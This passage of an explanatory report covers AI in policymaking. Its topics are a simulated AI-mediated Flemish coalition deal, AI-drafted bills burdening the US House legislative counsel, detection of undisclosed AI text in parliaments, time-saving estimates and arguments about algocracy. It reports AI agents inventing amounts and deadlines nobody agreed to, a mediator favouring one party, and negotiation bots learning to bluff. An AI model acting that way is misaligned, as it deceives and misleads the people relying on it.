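Provisions without a valid source made up 28.9 percent of the total. Agents invented most of these during the talks, including a target of spending 1.15 percent of national income on education. Finance and budget had the worst results of the 22 areas. The agents often found the right theme but added amounts, deadlines or institutions that nobody had agreed to. In the invented city, a draft might include 12 extra evening buses from March even though no official has worked out the cost. Inventing such figures is a serious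 weakness in a mediator because parties often bargain over money.

After four rounds of talks, nearly half the simulated deal's provisions matched the real agreement at least partly. Like precision in the tests of consultation software, this figure measures how much of the simulated deal was real, but not how much of the real deal the simulation found. The study also doesn't compare the result with a plain list of the three parties' manifesto promises, some of which would have matched anyway. Gemma 3 came out in 2025, so its training text may have included the agreement. The AI's labels, which no human experts checked, count a provision as absent whether the real agreement left it out or contradicted it. For example, the simulation made a means test for social housing voluntary, while the real agreement made it compulsory.

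Van Mulders and colleagues also estimated how much each party had shaped the simulated deal. N-VA had 40.0 percent of the influence, CD&V 31.8 and Open Vld 28.2. The two smaller parties had more influence than their shares of the coalition's seats, which were 27.1 and 22.9 percent. That is plausible, because the coalition held 70 of 124 seats and would have lost its majority if any one of the three had left. N-VA's lead is less informative, because the formateur used the model trained on N-VA's manifesto, although it was instructed to act as a neutral broker. In early trials, an untrained model in that role had favoured moderate parties, even though it had information about each party's voting power. Whoever sets up an AI mediator can therefore influence which parties the deal favours.

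Tracing sources may be the most useful part of the study for real negotiators. Before the fictional council's parties discuss an AI draft, officials could mark each clause with the manifesto passage, consultation reply or negotiator's request it is based on. They would send any clause without a source back to the negotiators and ask the finance office to confirm every amount.

### Use in real negotiations

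As of December 2026, there is no documented case of political parties using an AI mediator to broker a coalition agreement or a deal on a bill. German parties had the opportunity in October 2021, when an industry association and two AI companies launched the tool coalition.builders at the start of exploratory talks. It compared party manifestos and drafted proposals for a coalition agreement, according to KI Bundesverband's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz zu schnellen Koalitionsverhandlungen* (2021). Its backers promised it would show the overlaps within seconds and spare the parties tedious work on details. There is no sign that the negotiators used it.

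Parties use AI for their own work. The Dutch farmers' party BBB used ChatGPT to help write its 2023 election programme, according to The Brussels Times' *ChatGPT helping Dutch BBB party with its election programme*. Negotiators may also be using chatbots privately, for example to ask how to answer the other side's offer, which would leave no public record. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) describes a study of undisclosed AI use in other political work.

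Diplomats have gone a little further, mostly by using AI to prepare for talks. The closest documented case to AI brokering was in Bonn in July 2025, when climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI to organise their priorities and find common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). They were aligning their own positions, which is easier than bargaining with an opponent. Other uses are less directly involved in negotiation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) reported on language models that analysed public opinion for peace processes, and on a chatbot trained on 1,500 documents about Sudan, many about past peace agreements. The chatbot is meant to help young people who want to contribute to peacebuilding. The Centre for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,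 has been developing a model to help Western diplomats in talks on Ukraine, according to The Living Library's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself an AI "second brain" that organises speeches, transcripts and other material. But in The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026), he says "you can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability."

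Walmart already uses a chatbot from the company Pactum to renegotiate terms with smaller suppliers, and the chatbot has closed most of the negotiations it handled, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf*. A supplier contract is much easier to negotiate than a coalition agreement because the two sides argue over a few terms with a clear money value, and the people who sign don't have to win over a parliamentary group or face voters afterwards. The same report warns that negotiation bots can learn to bluff, so if two political parties each used one, the bots might exaggerate more than the parties' human negotiators would.

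For now, the safest use in the invented city is private preparation. Each party could use its own AI system to search for packages that the party would accept and the other side might accept, without sending its limits to a shared mediator. The negotiators would then exchange offers themselves. If they got stuck, they could give a shared mediator only their public positions and ask for five packages, each with a named source for every clause. Each party would answer yes or no in private, and the mediator would reveal only the packages both had accepted. This process would no longer reward the party that exaggerates most, but a party could still refuse a good deal in the hope of a better one, or stall until the election.

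## Turning an agreement into legal text and checking it

Suppose the Civic Party and the Suburban Alliance agree. Drivers will pay £5 to enter the centre at peak hours, 60 percent of the revenue will go to suburban buses, and carers on night shifts will pay nothing. The charge will start once the later evening buses are running. The agreement fits on one page, but a city lawyer then has to turn it into a bylaw that the council can enforce against someone who doesn't want to pay.

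### What a draft has to contain

The lawyer needs definitions first. "Carer" might mean only paid workers, or it might include a woman who looks after her sick father, and the negotiators may never have discussed which they meant. The draft also needs cross-references, which connect one section to another or to an existing law. To change an existing rule, the lawyer usually writes an instruction, such as replacing "30 minutes" with "20 minutes" in section 4 of the parking bylaw. The instruction works only if section 4 still contains "30 minutes".

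The bylaw also has to name an official who certifies that the buses are running, because "once the buses are running" doesn't set a date. The enforcement sections specify the penalty, who collects the money, and where drivers can appeal. National law must give the city the power to do each of these things, or a court may strike the bylaw down.

Here is a short version of the charge:

1. A person who drives a vehicle into the charging zone at peak hours must pay £5.
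2. Section 1 does not apply to a care worker travelling to or from a night shift.
3. "Care worker" means a person who provides care for pay.

Small errors would change who has to pay:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Into the charging zone" becomes "in the charging zone" | Residents who only drive within the centre owe £5, even for moving a parked car across the street |
| "Provides care for pay" becomes "is employed to provide care" | Self-employed carers lose the exemption |
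| The lawyer inserts a new section 1 about the start date and forgets to update the old section 2 | The exemption refers to the start date instead of the charge, so every carer owes £5 |

A judge might overlook the third error as an obvious slip, but a carer would have to go to court to find out. All three versions read smoothly, so a councillor skimming the bylaw would probably miss the errors. A chatbot drafting the bylaw has no explanation of what the negotiators meant unless somebody provides one, and it may not have the current parking bylaw either.

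### Repairing AI drafts in the US House

The best-documented problems with AI drafts come from the US House of Representatives, where the Office of Legislative Counsel drafts bills for members and committees. In 2026 Politico's Owen Dahlkamp reported that AI drafts were straining the office, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked with it. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* recounts his findings and compares them with the office's testimony. Congressional staff and outside groups write bills with Claude and ChatGPT, then send them to the office. One person who has advised the office on AI said its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it from scratch.

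That is plausible because a finished draft contains many decisions. Before repairing an AI draft, a lawyer has to work out which decisions the lawmaker made and which the chatbot filled in, whereas a lawyer starting from scratch can ask the lawmaker about each one.

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to tell whether a sum should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. A $1,000 deduction saves $220 for somebody taxed at 22 percent, while a $1,000 credit can cut that person's tax bill by the full $1,000. A grant can also reach people who owe no tax. Another person who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist, compared wrong statutory references to software bugs, and expects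 AI to introduce thousands of them.

Warren Burke, who now heads the office, testified at the House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026) on 17 March. According to The Next Web, he warned in his written testimony that the office expected AI to add to its work soon. He added that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. This supports the anonymous adviser's account but also suggests that lobbyists' drafts were causing similar trouble before chatbots existed.

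The office already had plenty to do. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced, and another 21,484 amendments. With the 68 attorneys it had in the second year, that comes to about 380 documents per attorney per year. It has hired quickly since 2018, but the new attorneys have less experience:

| | 2018 | April 2025 | March 2026 testimony |
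|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 47 | 73 | 78 |
| Attorneys with under ten years' service | 40% | 56% | 58% |
| Support staff | 21 | 23 | 23 |

In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) describes a "training bottleneck". The experts in each area of law also have to train the newcomers, so time they spend repairing a bad draft delays the training that would eventually reduce their workload.

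The figures don't show that AI caused the backlog. Members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015 and 2016, and almost four-fifths of the increase since then came before the Congress that began in January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Politico cited a 72 percent rise in requests to the office, but that covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress. Over the first 13 months, requests rose by 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239. If AI has added much work so far, it has probably done so by making each request take longer. The evidence for that is interviews and a general remark by Burke, not measured hours.

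### Machine-written law that reaches a vote

Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber. This is weak evidence that none exists, because one staffer said that people who use AI for this work tend not to talk about it. One case came to light by accident in the summer of 2026, when Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office left the words "Claude responded" in the summary it filed for an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Luna said that her staff had used AI for the summary but not for the amendment. A Republican aide in another office told The Washington Post, whose reporting the Inquirer carried, that he uses Microsoft's Copilot to write spending amendments.

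Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* reports that no regulations limit the use of AI to write laws or require a human drafter. The House's internal guidance does bar staff from using AI to finalise legislation. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most of the staff who spoke to The Washington Post didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement.

A bill can also reach the House without a lawyer reading it. By April 2025 the Office of Legislative Counsel had created a "formatting only" service for clients who bring their own text and don't want a legal review. This frees the lawyers for other work, but staff can also use the service for a draft written by a chatbot.

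In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. It stops the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had ChatGPT write it, revealed this only after the vote. The ordinance was short and narrow, so it was much easier to get right than a change to the US tax code. Still, its passage counts against the view of Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, who told Politico that AI can't draft legislation anyone would want to enact.

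Schuman's verdict is also stronger than the House evidence supports. The officials described drafts they received from staff and outside groups, some of whom may have given a chatbot little more than an idea. A fair test would give the strongest current models the lawmaker's full instructions and the up-to-date statutes. Lawyers would then fix AI and human drafts without knowing which was which, and record how long each one took.

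### Wrong advice and undisclosed text in other parliaments

An AI tool gave a member of the European Parliament wrong legal advice, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described the case at an event in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). Officials there are also worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist.

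A clerk can quickly expose an invented law by looking it up, but advice that cites real laws and draws the wrong conclusion takes far longer to refute. Lawyers have to read those laws, check how courts have applied them and explain the mistake to a politician who may prefer the original advice. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament is preparing new rules on AI and building a platform that gives members access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. The platform should keep sensitive files safer, but it won't by itself make legal advice more accurate.

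*From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which represents national parliaments, in which 88 percent of parliaments report using AI. That figure doesn't separate drafting from other uses. Some staff and members also use tools that their parliament hasn't approved, which makes the real extent of use harder to measure.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for AI writing in texts from the Swedish and UK parliaments. To build a detector, they took 1,400 texts from each parliament, all written before chatbots were publicly available. A language model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a new version from the summary. The researchers trained the detector on the original texts and the AI versions. It gives each word, and each pair of neighbouring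 words, a positive weight if it is typical of the AI versions and a negative weight if it is typical of the human ones. If the weights in a text add up to zero or more, the detector labels the text AI-written.

They then ran the detector on newer texts, first on each text as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph:

| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
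| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| UK, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |

The early figures give the rate of false alarms, because politicians had no public chatbot then. If the detector catches every AI-assisted Swedish motion and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, the true share for 2025–26 is (9.4 − 1.0) / (100 − 1.0), or 8.5 percent. If it misses some AI-assisted motions, the true share is higher. The detector flagged 3.5 percent of British texts in 2022, but the British false-alarm rate is less certain because ChatGPT was available for the last month of that year.

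None of the texts disclosed any use of AI, so it is hard to know what the politicians used it for. Minerva Suvanto says in Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI* (2026) that the researchers can't tell whether AI wrote a whole motion or only corrected its grammar. Realtid reports that about 300 Swedish motions in the latest session had AI-assisted passages.

News reports say that AI helps to write almost one in ten Swedish motions, but they leave out that the study excluded motions of under 2,000 characters, which made up more than half of the newer ones. Suvanto and colleagues also call the study's British texts motions, but these are written statements, which ministers use to announce decisions. Swedish motions are proposals from members of parliament, and British written statements don't change the law, so the study shows that AI text is spreading in parliaments but not that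 it is getting into statutes.

### Software that reports an error

Some of the checking can be done without a chatbot. The House's Comparative Print Suite is a program that shows how a bill's instructions would change the US Code, the main collection of federal statutes. It returns an error when it can't reliably place a change.

A similar program for the invented city would find section 4 of the parking bylaw, replace "30 minutes" with "20 minutes" and mark the change. If section 4 contained "30 minutes" twice, the program would stop and report the problem. A chatbot might change only one of the two and give no warning. Hershowitz told Politico that the House program produces no hallucinations. Its error messages also show the lawyers where to look.

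This kind of tool takes years to spread. Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019) reported that the House clerk hoped to offer the comparison tool to members and staff as early as 2020. The Office of Legislative Counsel already had the tool, but its staff had to check the results themselves. In March 2026 the Senate was still running a pilot, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026).

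Comparison software would be especially useful for large bills. The House adopted 338 amendments to its 2025 defence bill, which grew from 1,008 to 1,484 pages. Those amendments form 56,953 pairs. In any pair, both amendments might rewrite the same sentence, or one might change a term that the other relies on. No lawyer can compare all the pairs by hand, but a program could list those that affect the same section.

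The software can't judge whether a change is what the negotiators wanted. It would show that "into" had become "in", but someone who knows the deal must notice that residents would now have to pay. Such a tool can save lawyers a lot of searching, but it replaces little of their judgment.

A study by the House clerk and the Office of Legislative Counsel proposed two even simpler improvements, a website where staff can follow their drafting requests and a basic editor for changing the parts of a bill that have no legal effect. Both would cut down on emails to the lawyers. A group in the counsel's office is also evaluating Copilot, a general AI tool, for legal research. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico it made no sense that lawmakers and interest groups could draft with AI while the lawyers who check their work couldn't use commercial AI.

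### Who checks the congestion charge

The city could check its bylaw in this order, whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft:

| Step | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negotiators from both parties | Sign a page of plain instructions that lists who must pay and who must not |
| 2 | City lawyer | Writes the draft or reworks the AI's, and lists every choice that the instructions left open |
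| 3 | Council clerk, with software | Confirms that each cited law exists, each cross-reference leads to the right section and each amendment fits the current text |
| 4 | A second lawyer | Checks the definitions and the city's legal powers before reading anybody else's explanation of the draft |
| 5 | Transport and finance officials | Apply the text to test cases, and confirm that they can collect the charge and divide the revenue |
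| 6 | The same negotiators | Settle the open choices and compare the results of the test cases with their instructions |
| 7 | Council clerk | Publishes the text with all changes marked, and sends any later change back to step 3 |

The software check comes early because it takes little effort and can save a lawyer from studying an argument based on a law that doesn't exist. The lawyers shouldn't settle the open choices themselves. For example, whether the woman who looks after her father pays £5 is a political question, even if it looks like a matter of definition.

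Two officials separately decide who owes the charge in each test case, using only the text. The cases might include a self-employed carer driving home at 8 am, a resident moving a parked car, and a carer who stops at a supermarket after a night shift. If the officials disagree, the text is unclear. If they agree on an answer the negotiators didn't want, the text is clear but wrong.

A chatbot can help here by suggesting awkward cases. It might reveal that half the city's carers would have to pay, and an official can dismiss a useless suggestion in a minute. The officials should still decide the cases themselves, because they are the ones drivers will deal with when the first penalty notices go out.

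## How much time the whole process saves

AI could help officials in the invented city read the replies, write the options paper and draft the bylaw. Even if it made each of these jobs ten times as fast, the congestion charge would arrive only a few months sooner, because most of the time between the first consultation and the vote is spent on other things.

### Why a tenfold speed-up saves less than a quarter

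Suppose the charge would take 24 months without AI. These figures are invented, but they show how the saving works:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents send in replies | 3 months | 3 months |
| Officials read and summarise them | 1 month | 0.1 months |
| Officials write the options paper | 2 months | 0.2 months |
| The parties negotiate | 9 months | 9 months |
| Lawyers draft and check the bylaw | 3 months | 0.3 months |
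| The city gives public notice and holds hearings | 3 months | 3 months |
| The council pauses for the spring election | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 24 months | 18.6 months |

The general formula is:

new time = old time × ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the city, AI affects 6 of the 24 months, so f is 0.25. If s is 10, the new time is 24 × (0.75 + 0.025), or 18.6 months. Even if AI finished these three steps instantly, the rest of the process would still take 18 months. That would save about 18 more days, which is less than the parties would save by reaching their deal three weeks earlier.

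A real city might save less than this. The value of s has to account for the hours people spend checking the AI's work, and when the Independent Water Commission used Consult, checking took far longer than the sorting itself. And f should cover only work that the rest of the process has to wait for. If the lawyers already draft the uncontroversial sections while the parties negotiate, drafting those sections faster doesn't bring the vote forward.

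The city would save more time if AI also shortened the negotiations. If the parties settled in six months instead of nine, the total would fall to 15.6 months. But an AI mediator that can write a statement in seconds does little for parties that already understand each other's positions and dislike them.

Real laws also take a long time to negotiate. In the European Union's 2019–2024 term, laws that the Parliament and the Council of member governments settled at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Disagreement might not explain all of the difference, because laws that need a second reading may be more complicated. But much of the work is bargaining. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the European Commission held 973 meetings in that term, called trilogues, to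 try to agree on texts, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025).

### How faster drafting can slow the process

Faster drafting can make the whole process slower if it sends more work to the people who check the drafts. Suppose a team of lawyers can check 100 drafts a week. In a simple queue, where drafts arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the average time from a draft's arrival to the end of its check is:

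time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If 80 drafts arrive each week, each one takes 1/20 of a week to get through, or two hours of a 40-hour week. If councillors and lobby groups start using chatbots and the number of drafts rises by 19 percent to 95, each one takes four times as long, a full working day. With 99 drafts a week, each would take a whole week, and with 100 or more the backlog would keep growing.

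The delay grows this quickly because the lawyers have less spare time to catch up. With 80 drafts, a fifth of their time is free, so they can recover from a busy morning. With 95, only a twentieth is free, so one busy day can still be delaying drafts a week later.

Drafts that take longer to fix can slow the process as much as extra drafts do. If 80 drafts still arrive each week but repairs cut the team's capacity from 100 to 85, the average time is again 1/5 of a week. This case is closer to the drafting backlog in the US House of Representatives, where officials complain mainly about how long AI-written bills take to fix. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes text arriving at "alarming volume and velocity" while human experts' capacity stays about the same.

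The calculation is only an illustration, since a real office would put urgent drafts first and send hopeless ones back. In the same calculation, if AI tools raised the lawyers' capacity to 120 drafts a week and 95 arrived, each would take 1/25 of a working week, or 1.6 hours, which is less than before anybody used a chatbot. A council that buys software for writing drafts should therefore get software for checking them at the same time.

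### Waiting for the other side to give way

Both parties may spend some of the nine months of negotiation simply waiting. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) shows how waiting can be rational for each of them. Alesina and Drazen wanted to explain why countries run large deficits for years after everyone agrees that the deficits have to end. Ending them helps everybody, but one group has to pay the larger share of the new taxes. Each group therefore holds out in the hope that the other will give in first, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

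Each side keeps comparing what it would lose by waiting a little longer with what it can expect to gain. The expected gain is the chance that the other side gives way in that time, multiplied by how much the waiting side would gain from that. Suppose the Civic Party loses 1 point for every month without a charge, and a deal on its own terms is worth 10 points more to it than a deal on the Suburban Alliance's terms. It will wait another month as long as it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the Alliance will give way in that month. After each month without a concession, the Civic Party has more reason to think that the Alliance is more patient than it had hoped. Once it puts the chance below 10 percent, it accepts terms that it had rejected earlier.

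Alesina and Drazen found this pattern in several countries. The programme that stabilised France's finances in 1926 closely resembled one from 1924, and Israel's government had previously rejected many parts of its 1985 programme. These cases illustrate the model, but they don't test it against other explanations.

In the model, the delay depends on uncertainty about which side suffers more from waiting. If both sides knew, the one that suffers more would give in at once, because it could not hope to outlast the other. The delay also disappears if the two sides share the burden equally, since neither gains anything by holding out.

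Better wording changes none of this, but other uses of AI might. A tool that finds a package with a more even split would give the parties less reason to wait. Better estimates of how much delay hurts each party could also help, although each party has good reason to appear more patient than it is. AI could also prolong the standoff. Alesina and Drazen count lobbying among the costs of holding out, and in their model parties wait longer when those costs are lower. The Alliance could therefore hold out longer if AI let it produce objections and amendments at almost no cost.

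### Dates that stay fixed

Some delays come from required waiting periods. The invented city has to give public notice before a hearing, and residents need that time to find out about the charge, no matter how quickly officials drafted it.

Elections also set deadlines, and in those cases AI can give people more time to reach a deal without making the law pass any sooner. In January 2024, Table.Media reported that EU negotiators had until 9 February to settle 102 outstanding laws. The Parliament's last session before the European elections began on 22 April, and translators and legal editors needed the weeks in between to finish the texts. If AI had cut that work to two weeks, the negotiators could have kept bargaining until early April. More of the laws might have been agreed in time, but the Parliament would still have voted on them in late April.

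### Sweden's 78 days

Sweden recently went through a long standoff over forming a government, which is different from passing a law. In the election on 13 September 2026, the four parties opposed to Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson won 176 of the 349 seats. A candidate for prime minister in Sweden doesn't need a majority in favour, but is blocked if 175 members vote against. Kristersson's side had 173 members, so the opposition's candidate, Magdalena Andersson, could lose only one vote from her own side.

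She needed two parties that made incompatible demands. The Left Party would vote only for a government it belonged to, and the Centre Party refused to sit in a government with the Left, according to Demokraatti's *Ruotsin valtiopäivät äänesti* (2026). Xinhua's *Sweden's 78-day deadlock ends with fragile coalition in divided parliament* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
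|---|---|
| 18 September | The speaker asks Andersson to explore forming a government |
| 15 October | Parliament rejects Andersson, with only her own party in favour |
| 3 November | Parliament rejects the Centre Party's leader, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, with only her own party in favour |
| 29 November | The Centre Party's council votes 36 to 23 to join Kristersson's coalition |
| 30 November | Parliament approves Kristersson |

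The final vote was 127 for and 158 against, with 63 abstentions, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026). Kristersson presented his ministers on 4 December, 82 days after the election.

A language model could have written a coalition agreement for Andersson in minutes, but no wording could have both included the Left Party in the government and kept it out. Probably nobody needed a computer to find the alternatives either, since the parliament has only eight parties. On 18 September, Xinhua's *Swedish speaker tasks Andersson with exploring formation of new gov't* (2026) was already reporting differences over who would sit in the cabinet. The speaker also could not formally propose anyone before 29 September, which added some delay.

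The deadlock ended when parties changed what they would accept. The Centre Party switched sides after the Left kept to its demand. Xinhua's *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM* (2026) reports that Thand Ringqvist called the coalition her party's "third choice". ABC News' *Sweden's parliament hands Kristersson a new term* (2026) explains that the Sweden Democrats, a hard-right party that had supported Kristersson's previous government, gave up their demand for a place in the new one. This looks much like a war of attrition, in which parties eventually accept what they had refused. The parties were also under pressure because four failed proposals lead to a new election, and two had already failed.

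The new government still has most of its bargaining to do. Its four parties hold only 136 seats, and the Sweden Democrats have promised no support on future votes. The first big test, a vote on 2027 spending limits, is due on 9 December.

### What anyone has measured

No published study appears to have measured how AI changes the total time from a proposal to a binding decision. Governments have announced targets and projections, and they have measured the time saved on single steps.

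The US Department of Transportation has the most ambitious target. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, because Google's Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write it, ProPublica reported in January 2026. The 30 days don't include the review or the public comment period, which come later. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July the department's deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said AI was speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest tens of thousands of comments. The article gives no total time for any rule, and the time savings in its title are for software development.

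Officials in the United Arab Emirates projected that AI could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*. The government is still developing the system, so nobody can have measured the actual speedup. The country also has no political parties, so the figure would be weak evidence of how much time AI could save in a democracy where parties have to compromise.

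The closest thing to a real time saving is at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where an official says AI is cutting months off licence reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The NRC finished its safety evaluation of a new TerraPower reactor in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. But a 2024 law and several executive orders had also pushed the commission to work faster, according to Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026), so it is unclear how much of the gain came from AI. A licence review is also an expert judgement on one application, and rival parties don't have to agree on it.

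Outsiders can't easily measure how much time AI saves. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling notes that US agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), so they can't compare the rules that AI helped to write with the rest. Even if they could, a small difference would be weak evidence that AI saved time, because averages also change without it. The EU's average time to pass a law at first reading fell from 18 months to 17 between two parliamentary terms that mostly predate chatbots.

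A fair measurement would also have to include delays after the decision. Former US officials warn that courts may overturn rules written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Suppose the invented city saves 5.4 months with AI, but a court then spends a year on a challenge and strikes down the bylaw, and the city has to repeat the whole 18.6-month process, adding 30.6 months in total. If using AI raised the chance of this by 18 percentage points, it would add an average of about 5.5 months (0.18 × 30.6), which would cancel out the time saved.

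### Who needs the delay, and who pays for it

Defenders of slow lawmaking argue that time protects minorities. A night-shift carer may not hear about the charge until the notices go up, and then she has to find other carers, work out what they want and persuade a councillor to listen. The parties have staff to do this for them, so a faster schedule harms them less.

A slower process also gives people time to find errors. The kidney committee learned that its age-matching plan might be illegal only after it had published the plan and waited for objections. TaxProf Blog describes a similar safeguard in the US Congress, where Ward Hussey, the House's main drafter of tax law for much of the postwar period, would question staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before anyone wrote the text of a tax bill. In the mid-1990s the House's tax-writing committee began to require legislative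 language before its main discussion, so the text could be written before the policy was clear. A chatbot makes it even easier to skip questions like Hussey's. At the Department of Transportation, Zerzan told staff "We want good enough", while some of them warned ProPublica that mistakes in safety rules could lead to injuries and deaths.

Frequent changes also burden the people who have to follow the rules. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer in Dubai, expects the UAE's system to change regulations more often and says businesses will have to become more responsive (Pinsent Masons, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*). The government's white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law".

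The reply is that delay also harms people, because it keeps the status quo in place. If the charge would save 20,000 bus passengers five minutes each working day, they would lose about 195,000 hours in total from a delay of 5.4 months. Nobody notifies them of this loss, and they have no organisation to complain on their behalf.

Delay doesn't reliably protect the weak, either. In Alesina and Drazen's model, the group that suffers most from waiting gives in first and takes the larger share of the burden. They suggest this group will often be the poor, who have fewer ways to protect themselves against inflation. When France and Italy stabilised their finances in the 1920s, the costs fell disproportionately on the working class. A long negotiation over the congestion charge would favour whoever can most easily live with the traffic.

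The case for slowness is therefore strongest for the weeks when people can use the time to object or find a mistake. The three months of notice and hearings give the carer a chance to speak, but she gains nothing from a month in which her reply sits unread among 4,000 others. However, officials may not use the time they save to look for objections. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications without better decisions. The council could guard against this by committing in advance to use part of the saved time for scrutiny. If it added a month to the notice period, the charge would take 19.6 months, still over four months less than before.

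## Why some decisions should be made by people

Even with AI's help, the parties in the invented city spend nine of the 18.6 months negotiating. If the council let an AI system choose the charge as well, it could skip those nine months. The AI might also choose a better charge than two parties thinking about the spring election. Anyone who wants to leave the decision to people has to explain what the city would lose by letting AI make it.

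### If only results count

Some philosophers judge a decision procedure only by its results. The political philosopher David Estlund worked out where that view can lead, and Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, lays out the argument in four steps:

1. Political outcomes can be good or bad whatever procedure produced them.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at recognising good outcomes.
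3. If those people hold most or all of the authority, the procedure is more likely to be legitimate.
4. A society should therefore expect more legitimate decisions from an elite of those who know best.

Danaher considers algorithms in place of experts. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. People may choose such a system for its results, so it can arise without machines seizing power. Sætra argues in *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy* that if democracy is valuable only as the most effective way to distribute goods and make decisions, better AI will weaken the case for it.

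The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives the second step some support in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), where he says that people have "their own frailties, biases, limitations" and that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. It is fair to compare AI with fallible people, because the alternative to an AI is a real council, not an ideal one. But human biases differ from person to person. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that the biases of many human summarisers probably cancel out to some extent, while one model can repeat the same bias across a vast number of cases.

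A group can also do better than a single decider who knows more. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of 101 citizens has a 60 percent chance of finding it. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time would do worse, and 101 copies of it would do no better than one if they all made the same mistakes. Real voters share newspapers and party loyalties, so their majority would be right less than 98 percent of the time. Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI agents would be as varied as the citizens they replaced.

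The first step holds for only some parts of a decision. A charge that neither cuts traffic nor raises money is a failure by almost anyone's standards. But the kidney committee could not have learned from any forecast whose interests mattered more. Plato, in the *Republic*, compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm though none of them has learned navigation. The comparison is a good argument for letting a trained navigator steer the ship to a port, but it doesn't settle who should choose the port.

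Estlund himself rejects the third step, because knowing better does not give anyone a right to command. Someone whose neighbour is better with money does not have to hand over her bank account. Danaher prefers a mixed view, in which results and procedure both count. If only results mattered, he points out, officials could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate evidence. But on a mixed view, very good results might still outweigh a loss in procedure, so the strength of each procedural argument matters.

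### Power that citizens have given

A bylaw binds a suburban driver even if she voted against every councillor who passed it, and the city can fine her if she doesn't pay the charge. According to the argument from authorisation, nobody may use that kind of power over people unless those people have granted it. Voters granted it to the councillors by electing them but have not granted it to an AI, so the AI's choice of charge would only be advice, however good it was.

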